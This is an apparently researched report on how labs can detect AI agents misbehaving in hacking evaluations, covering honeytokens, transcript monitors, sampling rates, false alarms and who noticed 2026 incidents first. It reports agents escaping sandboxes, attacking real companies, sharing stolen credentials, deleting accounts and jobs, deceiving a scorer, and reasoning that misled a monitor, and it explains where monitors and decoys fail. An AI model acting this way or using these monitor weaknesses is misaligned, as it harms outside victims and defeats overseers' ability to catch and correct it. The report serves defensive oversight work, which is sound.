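AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its hacking tests, which run on simulated networks. All its other evaluations already had such controls. Staff must now justify internet access instead of treating it as the default, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. Some hacking tests will probably stay connected to the internet because AISI still wants them to be realistic. In those tests, AISI will have to judge what agents do on permitted sites.

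## What can canary tokens and other decoys catch?

A network monitor has to pick out harmful requests from the many harmless ones an agent makes. A decoy such as a fake password avoids much of this work, because ordinarily nobody has a good reason to use it. In a hacking test, however, trying passwords may be part of the agent's task, so its use of the decoy may not indicate harm.

### From planting to alert

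Canary tokens, also known as honeytokens, are the simplest decoys. A common kind is a fake key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes the version offered by Thinkst, a company that makes decoys:

1. The defender gets a key from Thinkst and writes a reminder of where it will go. Amazon recognises the key, but it belongs to Thinkst's own account and has no permissions.
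2. The defender leaves the key somewhere an intruder might look, such as a private code repository.
3. An intruder finds the key and tries it, because that is the obvious way to learn what it opens.
4. Amazon logs the attempt, and Thinkst alerts the defender. The alert includes the caller's network address and the function the caller tried to use.

An alert from a decoy AWS key can take 2 to 30 minutes because it first goes through Amazon's logging system, according to Thinkst's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken*. That could be too slow for a group of agents, since OpenAI's agents shared stolen Hugging Face credentials within half an hour.

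Other decoys work in a similar way but have different triggers.

| Decoy | What sets off the alert | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cloud key | Someone tries the key | An intruder may copy it and never use it |
| Document | A program opens the file and loads a hidden link | A tool that extracts only the text may not load the link |
| Web address | Anything requests the page | Automatic tools follow links too |
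| Decoy server (honeypot) | Anything connects to it | The intruder has to come across it |

Decoy web addresses produce the most false alarms, according to *Plant Honeytokens*, because programs that index documents or test code will fetch any link they find. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) describes a variant that raises the alarm as soon as a machine looks up the domain name.

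Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes how a fake AWS key exposed a breach. An attacker stole secrets from the company's code repositories and ran a scanner to see which ones worked. The scanner tried the planted key, which set off an alert.

Most of these tokens need an internet connection, so they wouldn't send an alert from a properly sealed sandbox. A lab would have to run the fake service itself, on a machine the agent can reach. It could also search for the decoy's text in everything the model reads and writes, which would reveal that the agent had found a key before it tried to use it. An ordinary company can't monitor an intruder this way. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (3 December 2026) combines honeytokens with inference hooks, which are checks built into the system that runs the model. Anthropic reports that the combination can detect and stop agents that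 exceed their task or escape a sandbox.

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that AI developers can find those files and remove them from their training data. If a model can reproduce the string anyway, it has probably trained on the benchmark or on text that quotes it. Unlike a canary token, a canary string doesn't send an alert, and it can't show that an agent has broken into anything.

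### Keys planted on public websites

Strangers find keys on popular websites within minutes. Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) describes an experiment in which someone used a planted GitHub key after two minutes. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* gives results from Cybenari, which planted credentials in several places and recorded the fastest use in each. The fastest use came in under a minute on npm, a registry for JavaScript software, and in about two minutes on PyPI and GitHub. It took 50 minutes on the text-sharing site Pastebin, 47 hours on a web server and 6.9 days on DockerHub, a store for software containers. These are the fastest times, so most keys may have gone unused for longer.

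Many of the programs that scan for keys don't belong to criminals. When a writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center posted canary keys to GitHub, almost all the attempts to use them came from a single company. The writer turned off the alerts because there were so many.

A lab would learn little about its own agents from a fake key on a public website, because strangers would use it first. The address a key was used from would identify a lab's agent only if the agent connected directly, and OpenAI's agents often used relays. Putting the key in a private system would prevent most use by strangers, but the public experiments don't show how soon an agent would find it there.

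### Experiments with human attackers

The largest controlled experiment on decoys is probably the Tularosa study, in which professional security testers spent a day attacking a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed results from 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. Everyone faced 50 real machines, and about half also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but could not be broken into. The researchers told some participants in each group that there might be deception on the network.

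Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The first alert came after an average of 20.6 minutes among those who had not been warned and 11.7 minutes among those who had. The warned participants may have gone looking for the deception. But fewer of them tried to log in to a decoy (11 of 30, compared with 22 of 30 without a warning).

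The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds because half of the machines were decoys and a single packet sent to any of them triggered an alert. An ordinary network scan would therefore set one off. A lab can use this setup where agents have no reason to scan, but scanning is the first step in many hacking tests, so the decoys would raise alerts about normal test activity.

In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues tested deception on the attacked machines and found that it prevented people from completing a data-theft task. This is useful to a company, but a lab mainly needs to know whether its agent will touch a decoy before it touches an outsider's system.

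### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers began putting out decoys for AI attackers in 2024, when Reworr and Volkov set up public servers designed to distinguish AI agents from other intruders (*LLM Agent Honeypot*). More recent experiments suggest that agents are easy to fool but don't always come across the decoy.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small model access to a mock database with a real leaked key and several decoys. In both sessions with decoys, the model found the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. Two sessions are very little data, but it is plausible that an agent with a working route doesn't explore because it doesn't need to.

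Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model, 20 in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the agent was caught and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak stopped all the thefts, so the fake key added no protection, but it did alert the defender to the attacker in 19 sessions. The agent's task included where to look, so the experiment shows that the agent would use a fake key in its path, but not that it would find one by searching.

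In further tests with groups of agents, those that used the fake key lost access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. One agent with a legitimate job also used the fake key, which seemed to have leaked, even though its instructions contained the correct one. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that a defender can easily reverse, such as blocking the agent for 15 minutes.

Larger models also run into decoys quickly when there are enough of them. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a web application's code and plan fake pages, links and credentials for it. If a visitor touched one of these, or attacked a part of the application that the model had marked as risky, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

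The researchers tested this on 40 applications with known vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of the real applications without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used, broke into 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. The router identified ARTEX after a median of 27 seconds on these applications and 20 seconds on 20 others.

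In 23 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the router identified the attack because ARTEX touched a fake page or another decoy. In the other 28, it recognised an attack on a risky part of the application. In one run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent page before it opened a decoy. Roh and colleagues did not test the same router without decoys, so it is unclear how many attacks the decoys stopped that ordinary detection would have missed.

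Agents may become harder to fool. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found that agents recognised 19% of well-known honeypots without help and 97% when their prompt explained the signs. *PHANTOM* (2026) argues that fake credentials made from a template can be recognisable as fake because they lack details specific to an organisation, such as its naming habits. But *Honeyval* (2026) found that decoy web servers run by language models fooled most of the agents it tested and usually kept them engaged longer than simpler decoys did.

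### Where a lab could place decoys

| Place | Example | What a touch would reveal | Would it come before harm to a third party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | A fake key in a settings file that the task doesn't use | The agent is trying credentials unrelated to its task | Usually, if the key belongs to a fake service run by the lab |
| In a shared service | A fake administrator password in the package store | The agent is exploring a service it should only download from | Often, because the agent may still be looking for a way out |
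| Just outside the boundary | A fake login on the machine that runs the sandbox, or a lab-owned server that agents should not be able to reach | The agent has escaped or found an open connection | Only if the agent reaches the decoy before a real outside system |

Ghifiardi's results suggest that a lab should first ask what its agents are likely to look for. OpenAI reports that on 8 July its agents were asking one another for evaluation material from Hugging Face. A folder of fake *ExploitGym* solutions in the package store would have attracted them, and no agent would have needed it to attempt a task honestly. If an agent had opened the folder that evening, OpenAI would have been warned about half a day before agents first harmed the Modal customer.

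Decoys inside the sandbox would probably not have helped in the two incidents where a fictional company shared its name with a real website, because the agents went straight to the address they thought was their target. But the lab could have named the company after a domain the lab owned and put a decoy server there. An agent that got out through a connection left open by mistake would then have reached the decoy, which would have alerted the lab.

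AISI's agents attacked a real project on a site they were allowed to use, so they might never have touched decoys placed elsewhere. AISI could not have planted decoys in the project because it belonged to strangers.

A lab can also give every run different decoys, so an alert immediately identifies the run where the agent found the decoy. OpenAI could have used this in June and July, when thousands of workloads shared one login. If an agent uses a fake key that exists only in another run, agents in the two runs must have found a secret way to share information.

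Outsiders can use decoys to learn whose agent is attacking them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes fake services that release fake credentials only after an agent supplies information, such as a written explanation. The researchers used the agent's answers to pick the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. This method could have given Hugging Face an early clue, although no outsider's list of candidate models would have included OpenAI's unreleased model.

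### How many decoys are enough?

Suppose an agent has a probability p of touching any particular decoy during a run. It misses that decoy with probability 1 − p. If it treats each of k decoys independently, it misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it touches at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows the result for two illustrative values of p.

| Chance of touching each decoy | 1 decoy | 5 decoys | 10 decoys | 20 decoys |
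|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

A lab would need 14 decoys to have a 95% chance of catching the agent if p were 20%, but 59 if p were 5%. Making each decoy more tempting can therefore greatly reduce the number a lab needs to plant.

No lab has published a value of p for its own tripwires. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) provides a rough guide. It describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes and puts something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. The bait was very tempting, and a forgotten password in a settings file would probably attract fewer agents. Simple measures such as explaining the sandbox's rules reduced the rate by up to 96%, so p also depends heavily on the agent's instructions.

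The formula can greatly overstate the chance of catching an agent if the decoys resemble one another. Suppose the agent recognises the decoys and avoids them all in half of its runs, and touches each with a probability of 40% in the other half. The average is still 20%, but ten decoys would catch the agent in only about 50% of runs, rather than the 89% given by the formula. Adding more decoys of the same type would hardly help, so a lab should use several types in different places.

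Agents' chances of touching a decoy also stop being independent when the agents share information. If ten agents search separately, and each faces five decoys with a 5% chance of touching each one, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. But if the first agent finds a real credential and posts it on a message board, and the other nine use it instead of searching, only the first agent's five decoys count and the chance falls to 23%. OpenAI's agents behaved much like this when they posted working Hugging Face tokens for others to use.

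Sharing information doesn't always help agents avoid detection. OpenAI's agent checked the 14 tokens before posting them. If any had been fake, checking it would have set off an alarm before the agent could warn others. Decoys help the lab least when an agent recognises one without triggering it and warns the rest.

### Using decoys in a hacking test

The lack of an alert is weak evidence that nothing has happened. If an agent had a 5% chance of touching each of five decoys, it would miss all of them 77% of the time. Decoys can therefore only supplement network and transcript monitoring. A lab can regularly trigger its own decoys to check that the alerts still arrive.

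False alarms are a more serious problem in cyber evaluations than in ordinary companies. If the lab puts a fake password on the machine the agent is supposed to attack, an agent that tries it is doing its assigned task. The lab can avoid these false alarms by placing decoys only where no valid solution leads. Before the evaluation, it can run a known solution to each task and check that the solution touches no decoys.

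This check is useful but incomplete, since an agent may find a legitimate solution that the designers overlooked. The lab may also have no working solution to run for some very difficult tasks. Safer decoys are ones that would be out of bounds for any solution, such as a login to the package store's administration page. For other decoys, the lab could pause the run and have someone read the transcript before deciding whether the agent did anything wrong.

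Decoys can also distort the results of a test. Among participants in the Tularosa study who received no warning, those who faced no decoys reported an average of 8.4 successful attacks, compared with 2.3 for those who faced decoys. A lab that mixed decoys with the real targets might underestimate how dangerous its model is. Decoys away from the targets should have much less effect, because an agent that stays on its task may never see them.

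An agent that notices a decoy may behave better because it suspects a test. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study in which "honeypot" means a tempting test scenario, found that suspecting a test usually reduced scheming, but that some models schemed anyway. To measure this effect, a lab could run some evaluations without decoys and compare the scores and misbehaviour rates with those from runs with decoys. The runs without decoys would need especially strict network controls.

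If a lab also uses decoys in training and penalises a model for touching them, the model may learn to recognise decoys and continue to misuse real credentials. The lab could notice this more easily if it kept some types of decoy out of training.

In August, OpenAI said it was adding detection measures that included "deception-based tripwires", but it does not appear to have published any results. The most useful figures would be how often agents trigger the tripwires, how many of those alerts are false, and how often agents cause harm without triggering one.

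## What can monitors that read an agent's transcript catch?

Network records and decoys can show that an agent touched something it should have left alone. A transcript also shows what the agent was trying to do, because it includes the agent's reasoning. People can't read thousands of transcripts that may each contain thousands of actions, so labs have another language model do most of the reading. This monitor receives part of a transcript and a description of the behaviour to look for, and flags whatever seems to match.

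### Before, during or after the action

The delay depends first on when the monitor reads.

| Arrangement | When the monitor reads | Shortest possible detection latency | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking | Before each action runs | Zero, since the lab can prevent the harm | An interrupted run |
| Alerting | While the run continues | Seconds or minutes, plus the time staff take to look | Staff time, sometimes at night |
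| Full review | After the run ends | The rest of the run, plus the wait for review | Staff time |
| Sampled review | After the run ends, for some runs | The same for runs in the sample, unlimited for the others | Less staff time |

The live monitor that Anthropic built after its July disclosure checks each command before it runs. If the agent seems to be aggressively probing the test environment or trying to escape, the monitor blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person.

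A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't stop the command, so its value depends on how quickly the agent does damage. Anthropic published a timeline of the most aggressive of the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. The model spent about 1,800 actions on its permitted target, then found the real company at action 1,816, began downloading users' email addresses at 1,841 and deleted an account at about 1,911. The run had 2,074 actions, and the runs behind Anthropic's incidents took 10 to 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, staff alerted when the model found the company would have had 7 to 25 minutes to prevent the download and about 30 to 90 minutes to save the account.

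A full review would have been slightly too late for that, because the attack started late in the run, one to four hours before the end. But if a monitor had read the transcript as soon as the run finished, Anthropic could have warned the company the same day, avoiding nearly all of the months-long delay.

### What a sample misses

Suppose a lab reviews a randomly chosen fraction s of its runs, and n runs are harmful. All n stay out of the sample with probability (1 − s)^n, so, as with decoys, the chance of catching at least one is:

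1 − (1 − s)^n

| Share of runs reviewed | 1 harmful run | 4 harmful runs | 10 harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 40% |
| 25% | 25% | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.9% |

A 5% sample would have had about a 19% chance of including at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs, and a 5% chance of including the single run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package. A lab would have to review 53% of all runs to have a 95% chance of reviewing at least one of four harmful runs.

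These figures assume that the monitor detects harm in every harmful run it reads. If it detects harm in only a fraction d of them, s in the formula becomes s × d. If a monitor reads a 5% sample and misses half of the harmful runs in it, the result is equivalent to reading a 2.5% sample perfectly, and the chance of catching at least one of four harmful runs falls to about 10%.

For the same amount of reading, a lab is more likely to see part of a long attack if it samples single actions rather than whole runs. Opus 4.7's attack lasted for about 154 actions, until the model lost access. A 0.2% sample of whole runs would have had a 0.2% chance of including that run, while a 0.2% sample of actions would have had a 27% chance of including at least one action from the attack. A 5% sample of actions would almost certainly have included several. However, one action can be hard to judge by itself,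 so the monitor may also need to read what came before it.

### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

Anthropic samples actions in this way. In an April 2026 risk update, it described two monitors that read transcripts after the fact. One reads only the agent's latest output, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which contains the earlier transcript.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
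|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Exchanges with consequential actions, from the most common agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the same rates for August and concludes that the cyber incidents all fell within the traffic sampled at 0.2%. That rate may overstate the coverage, since the system did not cover most evaluations, according to Anthropic's April update. Anthropic did log most evaluation runs, so it could reconstruct the incidents months later. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring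 to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

Gaps in coverage can matter more than the monitor's accuracy. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an employee's AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee's main agent started helper agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. People at Anthropic found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a record.

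The April update also gives detection rates for the monitor that reads prompts and outputs.

| Test material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Transcripts from an internal exercise in which people played the attacker | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or security risks | 5 of 7 |
| A difficult public benchmark for monitors | 87% |
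| The same benchmark with a long harmless stretch before the harm | 63% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The monitor did best on invented material. The seven real transcripts most closely resemble the 2026 incidents, but seven is too few for a reliable rate. The fall from 87% to 63% also matters because a cyber evaluation can contain many hours of permitted activity before anything goes wrong, as the Opus 4.7 run did.

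A monitor that reads each transcript separately can also miss harm that spans several of them. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time. OpenAI's agents divided their work among hundreds of runs in July, so one transcript might show an agent using a password but not which other agent had stolen it.

### False alarms

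Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, six of which contained a break-in. A monitor of this kind would be excellent if it recognised 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones.

- True alerts: 6 × 0.99 ≈ 6
- False alerts: 141,000 × 0.01 = 1,410

Only one alert in about 236 would be real. Researchers at Anthropic manually review about 50 transcripts a week, so 1,416 alerts would take them 28 weeks. Even if the monitor flagged a break-in within minutes, the lab could take half a year to learn of it.

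Anthropic's pipeline has a second stage that reduces the number of flags before people review them. Automated filters remove common types of false alarm, and a summarising tool picks out the most worrying cases. Anthropic tested this stage by planting the five transcripts from its internal exercise in a day of ordinary traffic. The second stage removed 95% of the first monitor's flags and kept four of the five planted transcripts.

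Applied to the 1,416 alerts, those rates would leave about 70 false alarms and five true ones, which researchers could read in a week and a half. But real cases could be lost too. Losing one of the four harmful runs that attacked the same company would hardly matter, but the other two were the only harmful runs from Mythos 5 and the research model. If the two stages made independent errors, the chance that both of those runs reached a researcher would be about 63%.

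Twice, the first monitor flagged a model for accidentally deleting large numbers of jobs, but the second stage did not pass the cases on to researchers. Anthropic thinks this was because the filters concentrate on a list of catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, the second stage of a later, stricter version cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but loses most of the true ones in two of the tests. That factor would reduce the 1,410 false alerts to about eight. A lab looking for harm to outsiders should probably accept a longer list of alerts than that, because missing a single run can mean missing the whole incident.

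Human reviewers can also mistake correct alerts for false positives. Anthropic found that this had sometimes happened with warnings about flawed training environments, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

False alarms are an even greater problem for live blocking, because the monitor makes a separate decision about every action. With a 1% false-alarm rate per action, a harmless run of 2,000 actions would set off about 20 false alarms. If one alarm ended the run, almost no harmless run of that length would finish. For 99% of them to finish, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one action in 200,000. A monitor can come near that rate only if it looks for something that almost never happens in harmless runs, such as an internet connection from a sealed test. Alerts are better suited to broader questions about whether an action is reckless, because a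 false alarm then takes up a few minutes of someone's time instead of ending the run.

### Anthropic's tests on its own incidents

In September, Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It reports that its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for them. It does give figures for the cyber classifiers in its released models, the auto mode in its coding product, and its offline monitor. Anthropic did not build the first two for this kind of failure, but it intends the offline monitor to catch unusually reckless actions as well as sabotage.

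| System | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from released models | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode, from Anthropic's coding product | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor, which reads reasoning after the fact | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

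The cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, since a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. But this is little evidence that they would be useful in evaluations, because they responded within the first 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while they were still reading the instructions. Those instructions described a hacking exercise, which the classifiers are supposed to block, so they would have stopped every legitimate run too. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, the classifiers still flagged many turns from before the agents reached the internet. The classifiers can recognise hacking, but a lab running a hacking test needs to know whether the target belongs to an outsider.

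Auto mode is a fairer test because it has instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. It checks each proposed action against a set of rules. When it denies an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. Anthropic judges that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. After a denial, Opus 4.7 usually stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was denied again. The research model's attack looked so much like an ordinary exercise that auto mode allowed 93% of the model's actions.

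After three denials in a row, the coding product shows the user a question. Nobody is watching an evaluation that runs overnight, so a lab would have to alert someone on duty instead.

The offline monitor would probably have missed what Anthropic considers the most serious of the three incidents, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat its actions as harmless. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, roughly the share that an earlier version of the monitor had flagged in ordinary internal traffic, so the flag rate alone did not distinguish the incident from that traffic.

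When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. The evidence had been in the transcript, but the agent's account of it had misled the monitor. In another experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, without what had come before. These copies were also much more likely to see signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run.

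Removing the reasoning would not be enough by itself, because the monitor flagged the research model only when that model wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had done. The model's commands and their results did not set off the monitor, perhaps because it is hard to tell from them that anyone came to harm. A lab could run the monitor once with the reasoning and once without it, and investigate a flag from either run. On these transcripts, that would have caught all three incidents, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

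Anthropic did not test its monitors on the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning might have had difficulty detecting it. In 87% of its passages of reasoning, the model treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. It raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%, and did not ask in any passage whether the attack was authorised.

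Monitoring would be easier if monitors were told what the agent was allowed to do. None of the prompts in the four incidents stated which systems were in scope, so a monitor had to infer this from the scenario. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write the permitted targets and actions into every prompt and to give the monitor the same information. A monitor can then check the agent's commands against a list of permitted addresses, even if the agent is wrong about its surroundings.

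### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught the July attack?

Before July, OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning mainly when staff used models for coding, and paid less attention to its research workloads, including the cyber evaluations. It has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation, and says the present system would have paged the security team "more than a day" before models breached Hugging Face.

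That is plausible, because the misbehaviour was common in this evaluation. About 1,200 agents used the message board, so even a 1% sample of runs would have included about a dozen of these agents. A mediocre monitor run on every transcript would have had hundreds of chances to detect the misbehaviour.

It is less clear whether the page would have come early enough to protect everyone. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when the page would have gone out or what activity would have triggered it. "The breach" presumably refers to the moment at 04:38 UTC on 11 July when a Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential data.

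| Time (July 2026, UTC) | Event | Hours before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet | 76.5 |
| 8, 16:01 | Agents start the new message board | 60.6 |
| 9, 03:32 | An agent posts instructions for breaking into the Modal customer's application | 49.1 |
| 9, 08:30 | Agents run code in that application | 44.1 |
| 10, 04:38 | Latest page consistent with a lead of at least one day | 24 |
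| 10, 09:41 | An agent posts 14 working Hugging Face tokens | 19 |

Agents entered the Modal customer's application about 44 hours before the breach. OpenAI's claim would be true if the page had come at any time in the next 20 hours, when the first victim's system was already under attack. Even if the breach is dated from when the tokens were posted, a page one day before it would have come 71 minutes too late for the Modal customer.

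Staff would also have needed time to act. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. With the same delay, an alert would have had to reach them by 02:56 on 9 July to protect the Modal customer. Only the internet access and the new message board came early enough to trigger one. A monitor that flagged either within a few hours could have protected both victims.

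The claim is more reassuring for Hugging Face. Even if the page had come at the latest possible time and staff had responded just as slowly, they would have begun stopping the runs at 10:12 on 10 July. That was half an hour after agents shared the leaked tokens, but 18 hours before they reached confidential data on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI also tested auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every July transcript that OpenAI tried. The company does not say how many transcripts it tested or how often auto-review would have interrupted harmless actions. It also gives no false-alarm rate for the alert that would have come a day early. The July evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, a 1% false-alarm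 rate would have produced almost 200 false alarms along with the real ones.

Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already understood, and they built some of the monitors because of those incidents. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it recognise this kind of behaviour when it reviewed old transcripts. The tests show that the monitors can catch a repeat of the same attack, but the next incident may look different. In a better test, one team would plant unfamiliar incidents in live traffic and measure how long another team took to find them. Anthropic took a small step in that direction by planting five transcripts, but it did not report how long discovery took.

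### How reliable is the written reasoning?

All of these systems would be much weaker if agents did not write down their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. A monitor could still miss a great deal if models could easily tailor their reasoning to a reader, but OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offers encouraging evidence that this is hard for them.

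Anthropic's monitor for reasoning and outputs also had encouraging results in April. It flagged 96% of test conversations, chosen for their stealth, in which an agent secretly pursued a second goal. When researchers removed the passages that discussed the secret goal directly, it flagged 97%. But it flagged only 72% of single invented passages of reasoning, partly because it sometimes missed cases in which the model considered a harmful action and then decided against it. Finding those cases would be useful to a lab, since the model might take the harmful action in another run.

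The Mythos 5 incident showed that a model can mislead a monitor without hiding anything, by giving a sincere but biased account, and these results don't settle that problem. It is uncertain whether the model in that run hid something or gave such an account. Analyses of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, and Anthropic warns that models do not always write down everything they are thinking.

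Models can sometimes mislead monitors. METR and Redwood Research found that agents in the July attack had spent days trying to deceive an automated scorer. People still seem to be better than models at misleading monitors. In a three-week exercise described in Anthropic's April update, a METR staff member's best strategy got past the monitor almost every time, while the monitor caught 14 of 15 groups of attacks written by a model. That gap may narrow as models improve.

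Labs can also make the reasoning less useful to monitors through training. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good to a monitor, the model may learn to keep its real reasons out of the text. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but it reports that by spring 2026 errors in its training software had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise the reasoning by accident. When Anthropic later added a live monitor to training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid encouraging models to evade it. OpenAI faces the same risk as it extends its monitoring to training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company is expanding a version that checks single tokens. Because an agent writes its reasoning before it acts, a token-level check could in principle raise an alarm before the first harmful command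 runs.

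## Can a lab know of a compromise before the victim does?

A lab has the transcripts of an attack from the first minute, so in principle it can warn an outsider who has noticed nothing. Anthropic gave such a warning in July 2026. But in every case where published accounts show that an outsider detected an agent's activity on its own, the outsider did so before any warning from the lab.

### Who knew first

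Lowenstein Sandler suggests that the question most likely to matter after such an incident is "Who knew, and when?" The table shows this as far as the dates allow. A negative notification lead means the affected party knew first.

| Affected party | Who noticed first, and how | Lab's notice | Notification lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 13 July, from several security signals | 20 July | About −7 days |
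| Modal's customer | Unknown, though Hugging Face contacted Modal during its own response | Date unpublished | Unknown |
| Open-source project attacked in AISI's test | A GitHub user and a maintainer, probably by 28 July | By 4 August | Probably negative, by up to about a week |
| PyPI | PyPI's security systems, about an hour after publication | 24–30 July | Probably −24 days or worse |
| Two organisations Anthropic reached in July | Anthropic, from old transcripts | 27 July | Positive, size unknown |
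| Third organisation in Anthropic's July disclosure | Unknown | Between 27 July and September | Unknown |
| Victims of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | August or September | Unknown |
| Website attacked by an OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Unknown | By 4 August | Unknown |
| Google's and Meta's victims | Unknown | Dates unpublished | Unknown |
| DseWiki, a German programming wiki | A moderator, 2 June, from spam | 5 September, in public | −95 days |
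| Wikimedia | Wikimedia, by searching its own sites | None before Wikimedia's own report | Negative |

The last two rows mostly concern misuse of sites that anyone may edit, but the misuse still burdened their owners. Business Today (2026) reports that DseWiki's moderator spent every evening for six weeks deleting the agents' pages one by one. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) says that Wikimedia's servers handled millions of requests, and points out that the operator reported the problem and OpenAI did not.

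OpenAI may have known about DseWiki long before its public notice. Willison dates the end of the main activity to 22 June. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site. The Nightingale Collective, the independent researchers who uncovered the case, inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI's detection latency was at most 42 days, compared with an upper limit of 117 days based on the date of its notice. The moderator then waited another 75 days for an explanation, unless OpenAI wrote privately. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity.

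Labs also depend on their testing partners for this information. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website, according to OpenAI (2026). AISI stopped its runs on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August that one of them had involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI could not help look for victims during those six days.

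### Why beating the victim is a weak standard

Anthropic did better than OpenAI on notification lead, because two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing before they were warned, while OpenAI's victim, Hugging Face, had. But OpenAI did better on the time from first harm to warning, which was about ten days for Hugging Face and at least 88 for the victim of Anthropic's April incident. A lab could take a year to warn a company without security staff and still have a positive lead, because the company might never notice the break-in itself.

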